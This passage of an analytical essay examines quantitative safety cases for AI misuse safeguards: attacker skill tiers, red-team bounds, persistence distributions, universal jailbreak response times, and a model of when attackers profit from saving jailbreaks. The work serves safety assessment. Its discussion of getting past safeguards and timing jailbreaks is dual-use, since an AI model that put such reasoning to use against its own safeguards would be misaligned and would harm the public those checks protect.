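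**The estimate assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards.** Real attackers may instead look up the answer in a textbook or ask another company's model. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* cites research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, using combinations of simple public techniques. Red-team testers can use other models as tools, but the answers they submit must come from the assistant under test, so their curves don't measure how much time an attacker could save by getting answers from other sources. If using those sources cut the delay in the example from 60 days to 20, expected successes would rise from 0.008 to 0.018. The assumption therefore makes the estimate too low, and probably by more each year as the number of capable models grows.

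**The calculation assumes that attackers want a fixed number of answers per day, $Q$, and gain nothing from more.** Clymer and colleagues advise setting $Q$ at an upper bound for the whole path to harm, to be conservative. This is conservative only if the assessor also redraws $p_{\text{pre}}$ to match. If the harm still takes 200 requests, raising $Q$ from 2 to 4 a day cuts the work from 100 days to 50, and with $p_{\text{pre}}$ redrawn to reflect this, expected successes with safeguards rise to 0.022. But $p_{\text{pre}}$ is a separate input that depends only on time. If the assessor leaves it unchanged, the work still takes 100 days, which at 4 requests a day amounts to 400 requests. At the same 0.3 days lost per request, the delay doubles to 120 days and expected successes fall to 0.0025.

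### Where the attacker mix enters

Two of the inputs are explicit assumptions about the attackers. The risk is proportional to the number of attempts $a$, and the distribution $f_T$ determines how much a delay reduces it. Both inputs come from surveys of experts, so more red-teaming won't improve them.

The definition of a novice as an inexperienced person with less than $30,000 affects the calculation in less obvious ways. Experts use it when they estimate how quickly an attempt progresses and how likely it is to succeed. It also sets the standard that the red team has to beat and affects the safeguards. The developer in the example buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls below what a novice might conceivably spend. A $100,000 jailbreak would therefore remain available to richer buyers, whom the model leaves out.

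The safety case excludes everyone but novices on the single claim that the assistant can add to the risk only by helping novices along one particular path to harm. The evidence for this claim comes from experts who assessed tests of the assistant's capabilities. Such tests could support the claim if they showed that the assistant can't teach a specialist anything, which may well be true of a weak model but becomes harder to believe as models improve.

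The claim amounts to setting $a$ to zero for every other type of attacker, but even a very small $a$ can change the answer. Suppose a well-funded team makes one attempt every ten years, and the assistant, with its safeguards in place, raises the team's chance of success by 10 percentage points. That adds 0.010 expected successes a year, more than all ten novices achieve with the assistant.

AI companies are also concerned about experts. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which gives "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example of who might benefit. OpenAI's highest level includes helping an expert develop a new threat. A calculation that covers only novices therefore can't show that a model is safe by either standard.

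For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues divide attackers into five tiers, from low-skilled to state-level. They estimate that unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. The lowest two tiers account for 73 percent of that, so an assessor who counted only those tiers would leave out about $18 billion. The inputs are the researchers' own illustrative guesses, and they describe the dominance of the lowest tiers as a modelling choice. The split is useful mainly as a reminder that leaving out the higher tiers also relies on a guess, and a rather extreme one, that they would add no harm.

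### A sudden universal jailbreak

The calculation so far assumes that the safeguards stay equally effective all year, but someone could post a universal jailbreak at any time. The developer in the safety case therefore keeps testing after release, and promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month if the estimated risk is heading above its threshold. Clymer and colleagues use a simulation to check whether a month is fast enough.

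In each run, attackers begin their attempts at random times. Their chances of success follow $p_{\text{post}}$ until a chosen day, when the universal jailbreak appears and the assistant starts to behave as though it had no safeguards. Attackers who are partway through keep their progress. For each one, the simulation finds the point on $p_{\text{pre}}$ that matches their chance of success so far and continues along that curve. It then adds up the expected successes on each day and converts them to a yearly rate of damage. Averaging many runs gives a curve of risk over time.

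With the paper's example settings, risk climbs quickly after the jailbreak, crosses the threshold after three months, and later levels off. A one-month response leaves a comfortable margin because a novice who gets the jailbreak still has months of work to do. A month would be much too slow for a harm that takes a few days, and Clymer and colleagues leave those cases as an open question. They also say the month is arbitrary and stands in for however long a developer conservatively expects to need.

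Like the main model, the simulation keeps the rate and timing of attempts fixed, even though news of a working jailbreak could easily tempt people to start. This wouldn't matter much at first in the 200-request example, because someone who started on the day of the jailbreak would need 100 days to finish, and the developer would have responded long before then.

Attackers who save answers for later are a bigger problem. Suppose the 60 days of delay are spread evenly over the work, so that the safeguards slow attackers from 2 answers a day to 1.25. If a jailbreak works for 30 days, an attacker who is active throughout gets 60 answers instead of 37.5. That saves 18 days of later work and makes the attacker 1.4 times as likely to finish. But an attacker who had just started could use the month to collect all 200 answers. This attacker would face 100 days of work instead of 160 and would be 3.3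 times as likely to finish, the same as with no safeguards. Restricting access afterwards would make no difference to them. The simulation can't show this because the model assumes that attackers gain nothing from extra answers on any one day. That assumption is reasonable for questions that come up only when something goes wrong, but not for instructions that an attacker can save and read later.

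A recent case gives some idea of real response times. Days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the US government shut down access to Anthropic's model over an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks, according to AI Frontiers. Fortune (2026) describes the measure as export controls, which Washington justified on security grounds. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* dates the controls to June 12 and says the standoff lasted 18 days. The standoff ended after Anthropic added a filter against one technique that Amazon researchers had flagged, and a US government testing centre reviewed the safeguards. The shutdown and the repair would both fit within a month, but they took a government order, and the technique was narrow.

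Researchers had reported the technique, which also helped. The simulation's three months start when the jailbreak appears, but the developer's one month starts when it notices the rising risk, so a jailbreak that went unnoticed for more than two months would use up the whole margin. If only a few people had the jailbreak, the total risk would rise more slowly than in the simulation, where every attacker gets it at once, though how much more slowly depends on who those people are.

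## Choosing the attackers' skill levels

The uplift model applies the red team's curves to the attackers, so someone has to decide how the two groups compare in skill. One option is to recruit a red team at least as able as any relevant attacker and treat its curve as a lower bound on the time real attackers will need. The other is to sort attackers into skill tiers and estimate a curve for each tier, either by testing people with similar skills or by discounting the results of more skilled testers.

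### A red team at least as able as the attackers

Clymer and colleagues use testers' results as a bound on what the assumed attackers could do. Their safety case covers only novices with less than $30,000. It rests partly on the claim that individual testers are "more competent on average" than individual novices, have comparable resources and have good reasons to try hard. To support this claim, they set conditions on who the testers are, how the developer pays them and what they may use.

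The developer finds testers by hiring contractors for their skill and credentials at getting past safeguards, and by running a public bug bounty to bring in a wider range of people and methods. Shah and colleagues would also keep the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, because the two groups might otherwise share blind spots.

Contractors get a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk their results imply, while bounty participants are paid only for requests the model answers. Contractors shouldn't own shares in the developer, because a launch is more likely if the red team fails. The developer also drops contractors who do much worse than the rest, to keep the others from getting bored or complacent.

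Testers may phrase requests however they like and submit the best parts of any number of conversations. They get every resource a novice could get, including research papers, paid crowdworkers and a cash budget, and they know at least as much about the safeguards as a novice will. The developer must not train the safeguards on the testers' requests, except through the routine patching that would also happen in deployment. Otherwise the safeguards could become good at stopping only these testers.

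An assessor who uses a bound doesn't need to know how jailbreaking skill varies among real attackers, which hardly anyone has measured. However, the resulting risk estimate may be far too high. Clymer and colleagues worry that very conservative tests will "cry wolf" and burden companies for no reason.

Even with a bound, developers still need to describe the attackers. *Safety Cases* (2024), an earlier paper by Clymer and other colleagues, points out that a developer can't argue that its red team is competitive with malicious people before working out who those people might be, what resources they have and how motivated they are. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that when developers state what their safeguards must achieve, they also name the attackers they considered and any assumptions they made.

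The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the EU's voluntary code for the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, sets a more demanding standard. Companies that sign it promise to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the scenario, where elicitation means technical work to bring out everything a model can do. A separate clause requires safeguard tests to include adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking, but it doesn't repeat the promise to match real attackers. The code suggests a PhD or three years of relevant work as qualifications for evaluators, but doesn't mention a track record of getting past safeguards.

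The code defines one attacker precisely, for setting security against model theft. This attacker is a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months, up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure. The code also lists the "potential number, capacity, and motivation" of people who want to misuse the model as a source of risk, but leaves the company to fill in the details.

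### Where the bound can fail

Even if every attacker works alone, the red team's curve is a bound only if the testers are at least as fast as the novices at every rank, with the fastest tenth of testers at least as fast as the fastest tenth of novices, and so on down. Being more competent on average isn't enough. In the 200-request example, attackers give up after 50 days on average. Suppose the safeguards delay every tester by 40 days, half of the novices by 5 days and the other half by 115. The novices' average delay is 60 days, 20 more than the testers'. Yet the novices achieve 0.0136 successes a year, more than the 0.0122 predicted by the testers' curve, because the fast half of the novices account for most of the successes.

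The bigger problem is that attackers can use jailbreaks other people find. Clymer and colleagues accept that a much larger pool of people can attack the safeguards after release, and that some of them may find and share jailbreaks without meaning any harm. The red team then has to match the most skilled or luckiest person in that pool.

Suppose 10,000 members of the public try to jailbreak the assistant in a year, mostly for fun, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a universal jailbreak. The developer hires 30 testers who are each ten times as likely to find one. If the searches are independent, there is a 26 percent chance that at least one tester succeeds, while an average of ten members of the public would succeed. The developer would need about 300 such testers for a 95 percent chance of finding a universal jailbreak. Something similar happened with the intermediate version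 of Anthropic's classifiers, when experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks that its participants had missed.

Giving testers an advantage, such as looser thresholds, can partly make up for their lack of skill. But nobody has measured how large a skill gap a given advantage closes, and even with an easier target, thirty testers won't think of everything that ten thousand attackers would. Continuous testing after release works better, because testers who search the internet can pick up what the public finds. It still misses jailbreaks that circulate privately, and it comes too late to improve the estimate a developer needs when deciding whether to release the model, so the bound is weakest at that point.

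### Sorting attackers into skill tiers

Tiers let an assessor say that safeguards stop most amateurs but few professionals, which a single bound can't express. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues that red-teaming research should prioritize realistic threat models, and tiers are one way to do that. Tiers also fit the sum over attacker types, which needs a separate chance of success for each type.

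However, the tiers need definitions, and developers haven't agreed on any. Zhang (2026) collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies of twelve AI developers for *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker for either weapons or cyberattacks. Others use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. One of the most specific descriptions, from the small developer Magic, is of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million in computing.

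The labels also conflict. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background, while Microsoft gives "STEM education" as an example of medium skill. A biology graduate could therefore be a novice in one company's assessment and a medium-skilled attacker in another's, and might have too much experience to count as a novice under Clymer and colleagues' definition. Two companies could both report that their safeguards stop novices but be referring to people with different levels of skill.

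Zhang describes five more exact tiers for people who steal models. They come from RAND, a research organisation, and run from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The second tier, for example, is one person proficient in information security, with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment. For misuse, Zhang proposes a similar scheme that grades attackers on six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would write down the attacker's profile before testing, as medical researchers register a plan before a trial, so that they couldn't choose an attacker that suits the results afterwards. The profile would also determine whether a fair test allows, say, 5 or 100 tries per request.

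Even with good definitions of the tiers, an assessor still needs a curve for each one. A developer can test a novice tier directly by hiring people with the right background and giving them the right budget. It can't hire a ransomware gang or a state intelligence service, so for the top tiers it has to use the strongest testers it can find and hope they are strong enough.

Testing only experts and discounting their results for weaker attackers is cheaper, but the risk estimate can then depend more on the discount than on the test. In the 200-request example, safeguards delay expert testers by 60 days, and expected successes are 0.008 a year. If the assessor assumes that novices take three times as long to get past the safeguards, the delay rises to 180 days and expected successes fall to 0.0007 a year. Tripling the delay reduces the estimate by a factor of 11 because the share of attackers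 who persist is assumed to fall exponentially with delay. An assessor needs evidence from actual novices to justify the discount, and with that evidence could use the novices' own curves instead.

### The UK study of three kinds of fraudster

The AI Security Institute built attacker profiles into a large test, described in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026). The test used scripts for romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Each crime had versions for three profiles: a lone criminal with limited technical skills, a lone criminal who knows programming or cybersecurity, and an organised group that may have specialised roles. Each script had twelve prompts, two for each of six stages from planning to scaling up. One version openly stated the criminal purpose, and another asked for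 the same information under an innocent pretext.

The researchers ran 20,088 evaluations on 14 models, the newest from 2025. Another AI model scored the answers from 1 to 6 for how directly a criminal could use them, where 1 was a refusal and 4 was material ready for use. It gave 88.5 percent of the answers a 1 or 2.

The profile made very little difference. The table shows the gap between each factor's highest and lowest effects on that score. The researchers used an ordered logistic regression, so raising $e$ to the power of the gap gives the approximate change in the odds of a higher score.

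| Factor | Gap in effect | Odds of a higher score multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 4.82 | 124 |
| Innocent or openly criminal wording | 2.86 | 17 |
| Type of fraud | 1.92 | 7 |
| Attacker profile | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| Jailbreak added to the system's instructions | 0.03 | 1.0 |

The attacker profiles in this study changed only the scripts, not anyone's skill, so the result doesn't show that skill hardly matters. Mai and colleagues fixed every prompt in advance, so an "organised group" couldn't learn from a refusal, try a new approach or judge which answers were any good. They also tested only low-effort jailbreaks and say that more sophisticated ones would probably work better. The result is still useful because it shows that these models gave about the same help whether the request suited an amateur or a professional.

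The other rows are more informative about skill at getting past safeguards. Asking under an innocent pretext takes little expertise, but it raised the average score by 0.86 points. Knowing which model to use mattered even more. Two of the models were "uncensored" versions, retrained to remove their safeguards. Their answers scored 4 or higher 22.5 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 percent for all models together. The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* notes that such models are widely available. A fraudster who downloads one needs no jailbreaking skill, although the model may be less capable than the best commercial ones.

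### Getting past safeguards and causing harm are different skills

Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone inexperienced in the field of the planned harm. Someone who knows no biology but has spent two years jailbreaking chatbots for fun would count as a novice, yet could jailbreak a model faster than many of the hired contractors. Conversely, an experienced hacker may never have tried to jailbreak anything. An assessor who gives each tier one overall skill level assumes that expertise in the field and skill at jailbreaking go together.

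The hospital example made that assumption, since its skilled criminals were better than its novices at both. Suppose someone now posts a universal jailbreak that gives everybody a 90 percent chance of getting past the safeguards for as long as it works. The table shows harm as a yearly rate, again assuming $10 million of damage per success.

| | 100 novice attempts | 2 skilled attempts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
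| Chance of completing the harm once past safeguards | 1% | 20% | |
| Chance of getting past safeguards, before the post | 5% | 50% | |
| Yearly harm, before | $0.5 million | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Chance of getting past safeguards, after the post | 90% | 90% | |
| Yearly harm, after | $9 million | $3.6 million | $12.6 million |

The post gives novices the same access as experts, but not the same ability to use it. Total harm rises fivefold, and the novices' share of it rises from 20 to 71 percent. If the skilled criminals had been good hackers but poor jailbreakers, with a 5 percent chance of getting past the safeguards, total harm would have started at $0.7 million and risen 18-fold. So the assumption that the two skills go together affects only the estimate before the post.

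Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (2026) keeps the two skills apart. The company published it after restoring access to Claude Fable 5, as a common language for developers and governments to discuss how bad a given jailbreak is. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

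- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score is for output at the level of a cybersecurity expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts.
- Breadth: how many different targets, tasks or types of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack.
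- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the jailbreak in the first place.

Capability gain concerns attackers' skill at hacking, ease of weaponization concerns their skill at using language models, and discoverability concerns the sharing of jailbreaks. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full discoverability score, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero. A jailbreak's score could therefore go from zero to full as soon as someone publishes it, with no change to the model or its safeguards. A developer that uses the scale to forecast risk should score each jailbreak twice, once as things stand and once as if it were public.

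The scores also depend on what other tools are available. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could find the flaw at the time, the jailbreak would be serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the rating drops to CJS-0. A tier's chance of completing the harm also needs regular updating, because it includes help from the tools attackers already have.

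The scale can't replace an attacker mix because it doesn't count attackers. Only jailbreaks that provide or speed up expert work get its top capability score, but in the hospital example novices cause most of the harm after the post because there are so many of them. Staff can raise a rating when they think the formula underestimates the risk, which is sensible but brings back an unstated judgement about who the attackers are.

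Because attackers can share ways past safeguards, there is good reason to treat the two skills differently in the risk calculation. A shared method can change everyone's chance of getting past safeguards at once, so it makes sense to give all tiers the best testers' curve, or at least to calculate the result both with that curve and with separate ones. Separate tiers remain useful for the chance of completing the harm, which depends on hands-on ability that attackers can't get from reading a post.

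That second gap may be closing too, since a capable model can supply some of the missing expertise. Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with only internet search. Answering questions is very different from carrying out an attack, but the result is a reason to re-estimate a novice's chance of success for each new model. If that chance rose from 1 percent to 5 percent in the hospital example, the novices' harm after the post would rise from $9 million to $45 million.

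### What banned accounts show about attackers' skill

Records of real misuse could in principle replace some of these guesses. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared their activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard database of the techniques attackers use. The data cover 13,873 actions, according to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*.

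The least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic concludes that the number of techniques is no longer a good sign of skill, because AI can do technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) likewise say in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, the longer report behind the study, that the patterns challenge the practice of judging risk by technical sophistication or breadth of techniques. A state-sponsored espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 used 30 techniques, a number comparable to that of many medium-risk attackers, yet got the maximum risk score of 100. The most dangerous attackers stood out for building systems that let the model link the stages of an attack and run them with little human input.

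The attackers also seemed to become more dangerous. Anthropic's scoring system rated 33 percent of them as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56 percent in the next six. Over the same year, they shifted from using AI to break into networks towards using it once inside.

These figures cover only attackers whom Anthropic caught and whose accounts had enough detail for a thorough assessment. Both conditions could distort the comparison of skill levels. Skilled attackers are presumably better at avoiding detection, or use models on their own computers, where no company can ban them. A beginner who tried two things and gave up might not leave enough detail to be included. If so, 16 techniques is typical of only the busiest beginners, and the real gap between beginners and experts is wider than four techniques.

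The rise in risk has a similar weakness. Going from 33 to 56 percent multiplies the odds that an account in the sample is medium risk or higher by 2.6. The figures would look the same if the attackers hadn't changed but Anthropic had become 2.6 times better at catching and documenting the riskier accounts relative to the others. A company that spent the year investigating serious attacks would hopefully get better at detecting them. It's also quite plausible that attackers became more dangerous as the models improved. Both explanations can be true, and the percentages alone can't separate them.

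So an assessor shouldn't copy the proportions in such a sample into an attacker mix, but caught attackers can show that certain things happen. The study shows that some people with little skill use AI for a wide range of attack techniques, which is enough to reject an assessment that assumes none do. It doesn't show how often their attacks succeeded. Banned accounts can also test a claim that no real attacker would do better than the red team. The claim is false if even one of these accounts got past safeguards that had defeated the whole red team under the same conditions. Finding no such account supports the claim only weakly, because the attackers most likely to beat the red team are also the most likely to be missing from the sample.

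## Choosing how persistent and patient the attackers are

Attackers' skill determines how long they need to get past the safeguards, but they succeed only if they are persistent enough to keep trying that long. The 200-request example assumes that the time attackers keep trying follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 50 days. It uses this distribution only for convenience, because the mean is enough to describe it. A different distribution with the same mean can give a very different risk.

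### The average and the tail

Suppose instead that most attackers quit early and a few carry on for years. One curve with this shape is

$$S(t) = \left(1+\frac{t}{50}\right)^{-2}$$

where $S(t)$ is the share of attackers still working after $t$ days. The average is again 50 days. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because the share of very persistent people shrinks much more slowly than under an exponential curve. The rest of the example stays the same, so the work takes 100 days without safeguards.

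| | Exponential | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Average persistence | 50 days | 50 days |
| Half have given up by | Day 35 | Day 21 |
| Still working after 100 days | 13.5% | 11.1% |
| Still working after 160 days | 4.1% | 5.7% |
| Still working after 500 days | 0.005% | 0.8% |
| Safeguards adding 60 days cut risk by a factor of | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Safeguards adding 400 days cut risk by a factor of | About 3,000 | About 13 |

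The choice of curve makes a modest difference with a 60-day delay, but with a 400-day delay, the exponential curve implies one success every 110,000 years and the heavy-tailed curve implies one every 600 years.

The curves diverge because they imply different things about people who have already lasted a long time. Under the exponential curve, someone who has worked for 100 days will go on for another 50 on average, just like a beginner. Under the heavy-tailed curve, that person will go on for another 150 on average, because the less determined attackers have already quit. This exact curve can arise when each person quits at a steady rate but some people's rates are much lower than others'. That is more believable than everyone being equally persistent, but it doesn't determine how heavy the tail should be.

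The tail also limits what better safeguards can achieve. To cut the risk tenfold, safeguards must add 115 days under the exponential curve and 324 under the heavy-tailed one. To cut it a hundredfold, they must add 230 days under the first and 1,350 under the second.

A heavy tail is not always the conservative assumption. Without safeguards, it gives a lower risk than the exponential curve (0.022 expected successes a year instead of 0.027), because more people quit before day 100. It can also lower the uplift. If the work takes 200 days unaided, a heavy tail raises the number of people who would have succeeded anyway. With the 60-day delay, uplift is then 0.0033 successes a year, compared with 0.0045 under the exponential curve, even though total risk is higher. The 400-day comparison is relevant only to harms that these attackers can't complete without the assistant, since a sensible attacker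 wouldn't spend 500 days on something they could finish alone in 200.

In this example, the average is almost useless. The calculation depends only on the share of attackers still working on the day the work would be finished, which is day 100 without safeguards and day 160 with them. An assessor who surveys experts should therefore ask for those shares directly, instead of asking for an average and using a formula to calculate the shares from it.

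### Harms that need one success and harms that need several

Whether a few very persistent people raise or lower the risk depends on how much an attacker has to achieve. Suppose each try at a harmful request has a 1 percent chance of working, and attackers make ten tries on average. In one population, everyone makes ten tries. In another, 99 percent try once and the other 1 percent try 901 times. If the tries are independent, as the formula for repeated tries assumes, the average attacker's chance of causing the harm is as follows.

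| | Everyone makes 10 tries | 99% make 1 try, 1% make 901 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm needs one success | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| Harm needs five successes | 0.000002% | 0.95% |

If the second population is the real one, an assessor who assumes everyone makes ten tries will overestimate the risk of the one-success harm almost fivefold and underestimate the risk of the five-success harm by a factor of nearly 400,000.

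For the one-success harm, an attacker's early tries add the most to the chance of success. The first ten raise it from zero to 9.6 percent, but the last ten of 901 add almost nothing because the attacker has almost certainly succeeded already. A graph of this chance against the number of tries rises steeply and then flattens, a shape called concave. Taking tries away from many people and giving them to a few therefore wastes most of those tries.

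Five successes take 500 tries on average, so an attacker who makes only ten tries has almost no chance of reaching five. The chance becomes substantial when one person makes hundreds of tries, instead of many people making ten each. Up to about 400 tries, each additional try adds more to the chance of reaching five successes than the one before, and after that the returns diminish. If the average attacker made 1,000 tries instead of ten, unequal persistence would lower the risk of this harm too. An assessor therefore has to judge whether the average attacker's effort falls short of what the harm requires. It may not fall short for frauds that need one convincing message, but it almost certainly does for projects that take months.

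A published estimate shows how much can depend on whether attackers try again. Sharma and colleagues model a scientific process in which every one of a series of steps must succeed. Each step works 95 percent of the time for someone using an unprotected model. With safeguards, the attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer, which works just as often, and a 40 percent chance of a partial one, which works half the time. That makes 77 percent per step on average. For a process of 50 steps, they report that safeguards cut the chance of finishing by a median factor of about 100,000. (Multiplying the average chances gives about 36,000.)

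In this model, however, a single failed step ends the attempt. If attackers can repeat each failed step once, with a fresh and independent chance of a good answer, the reduction falls from a factor of 36,000 to 13. With two repeats it falls to 1.8. Most of the reduction therefore comes from assuming that attackers don't retry. Independent retries are a generous assumption, since attackers may not know which step went wrong. Sharma and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration, and they say that non-experts could recover from some errors by asking again.

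### Evidence on how long people keep trying

Clymer and colleagues ask surveyed experts to estimate how persistent attackers are, but those experts have little evidence to draw on. The most precise records come from red teams. For the ten-question contest, Sharma and colleagues chose testers from 800 applications, partly for the time they could commit, and also had a language model score applicants on effort. More than half of the people invited still never became active, although counting as active took only 15 requests, at least three of them blocked. The active testers spent an average of about 26 hours each, based on the estimated total.

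That average could mean that everyone worked about 26 hours, or that ten people worked 400 hours each and the rest about four. These two distributions have very different tails, and we would need each person's hours to tell which one is right.

Anthropic also ran a public demonstration of its classifiers for a week in February 2025. It counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours in total, an average of 11 each. Its chart shows the same number of people passing the first of the eight questions, so the count appears to leave out anyone who quit before that. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, so a five-day test would have recorded no successes. Four people passed all eight on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, which may well have kept people going.

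Successful testers tend to have worked longer than these averages. Cunningham and colleagues report that the four jailbreaks that worked on every question against an older version of the classifiers took 27 hours on average, according to the people who found them. The only one that did so against the next version took 100 hours. These figures show how much effort was enough, but not how long the unsuccessful testers would have continued.

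The attackers in the uplift model differ from all of these in persistence. An attempt in that model takes more than two weeks, while 26 hours is less than a working week. Contest participants may continue for a prize when a criminal would quit, but they stop when the contest closes. Someone driven by an ideology or paid by a government may continue for years.

This difference in scale matters when interpreting expert red-team results. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the AI Security Institute's testing, Davies (2025) said the expert effort needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. This is probably the same comparison as the institute's 40-fold improvement. If casual users' persistence follows an exponential distribution with an average of two hours, the extra delay cuts the number who get through by a factor of 30. If attackers instead persist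 for an average of 50 eight-hour days, it cuts the number by less than 2 percent. The AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so the developer can hope only to delay these attackers for longer.

Automation also makes persistence harder to measure. The Star describes the institute's red team using an algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a single system until one worked. Someone with such a tool can make 901 tries without being especially determined. An assessor should therefore measure persistence in whatever attackers run out of first, which might be money or usable accounts rather than hours.

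Research on conventional computer attacks gives some reason to distrust the exponential curve. *Empirical analysis and statistical modeling of attack processes based on honeypots* (2007) timed the gaps between attacks on decoy computers. An exponential distribution fitted these gaps badly, but a mixture of an exponential and a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution fitted them well. *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* examined intrusions on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years and found that a Pareto distribution best fitted the time to the first intrusion. *Learning When to Say Goodbye* (2023) found a similar pattern in the time between sightings of known traces of attacks, such as suspicious web addresses.

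But these studies measure the time between events as the defender sees them. A long gap between attacks on one computer may mean that nobody was interested in it, not that somebody spent months trying to get in. Many attackers contribute to the same series of events, so the gaps also depend on the number of attackers. The studies are a good reason to try a heavy-tailed curve, but they can't be used to set its parameters.

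Known plots are closer to the behaviour of interest, but they are a biased sample. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had worked on chemical weapons for about two years. Someone who spent three weeks on a similar idea and then lost interest would probably leave no record. Known plots therefore make attackers look more persistent than they are.

Threat reports can have the opposite bias. When a company bans an account, its records show how long the attacker lasted before the ban, not how long they would have gone on. The attacker may then open another account and look like a second, equally short-lived attacker. Even when investigators follow one intruder closely, activity is a poor guide to persistence, because a pause can look like the end of the operation. In the 2012 break-in at South Carolina's Department of Revenue, the intruder returned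 in mid-October, after a quiet month, to test a back door installed on 1 September.

Better records would improve estimates of how long typical attackers persist, but would help little with the most persistent ones. At ten attempts a year, the heavy-tailed curve implies one attacker every twelve years who lasts 500 days, and the exponential curve implies practically none, so even a decade of perfect records couldn't settle which is right. Listing very persistent attackers as a separate type, with an openly guessed number of attempts per year, is probably clearer than leaving the same guess implicit in the choice of curve.

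### Attackers who save their jailbreaks

An attacker with a working jailbreak must decide when to use it. Using it now may lead the developer to find and fix it. Saving it for a later AI model could bring a larger reward if it still works. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from July 2026, presents a small model of this choice.

Let $h$ be the half-life of the jailbreak in months, so that its chance of still working after a delay of $\Delta$ months is $2^{-\Delta/h}$. Let $\tau$ be the number of months in which AI capability doubles. The essay assumes that a working jailbreak is worth one unit today and gains another unit with every doubling, so after $\Delta$ months it is worth $1+\Delta/\tau$. The expected value of waiting is the product:

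$$U(\Delta) = 2^{-\Delta/h}\left(1+\frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right)$$

To find the best delay, take the logarithm and differentiate:

$$\frac{d}{d\Delta}\ln U = \frac{1}{\tau+\Delta} - \frac{\ln 2}{h}$$

The first term is the proportional gain per month from better models, which shrinks as the wait gets longer. The second is the constant monthly risk of losing the jailbreak. The attacker should wait until the two are equal, which happens when $\tau+\Delta = h/\ln 2$. Since nobody can wait a negative amount of time, the best delay is

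$$\Delta^* = \max\left(0,\ \frac{h}{\ln 2}-\tau\right)$$

The jailbreak's average lifetime is $h/\ln 2$, so waiting helps the attacker only if this is longer than the time capability takes to double. With a half-life of 12 months and a doubling time of 4.3 months, the average lifetime is 17.3 months and the best delay is 13 months. By then the jailbreak has a 47 percent chance of still working and is worth four times as much if it does, so waiting multiplies its expected value by 1.9.

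The essay concludes that developers may be overestimating their safeguards, because they see only the attacks that people are willing to reveal now. Bounty hunters might have a similar reason to hold back if they expect a later contest to pay more. But the 13-month figure is much less reliable than the argument. Any delay from 6 to 22 months multiplies the expected value by about 1.7 or more, so even a perfectly calculating attacker would lose little by choosing another date in that range.

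The half-life is the least certain input. At the same doubling time, an attacker whose jailbreak has a half-life of one month should use it immediately, and waiting helps only once the half-life reaches about three months. With a half-life of six months, the best delay is 4.4 months. The essay mentions an estimate that secret software flaws survive for a median of about five years. With that half-life, the best delay would be nearly seven years.

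There is little evidence on where jailbreaks fall in this range. The narrow jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 led to a new filter within weeks, but only after researchers had reported it. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses votes on a jailbreak-sharing website to simulate which jailbreaks people would choose, and different ones dominate at different times. But votes measure popularity, and a jailbreak can become less popular while it still works. A private jailbreak should last longer than a public one, though its owner can't easily tell how much longer.

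The half-life formula also makes the exponential assumption that the risk of losing the jailbreak stays constant. If lifetimes instead have a heavy tail of the same shape as before, with the median still at 12 months, the best delay rises from 13 months to 20. A new model might also break many old jailbreaks at once, in which case most of the risk would come when the model the attacker was waiting for arrives.

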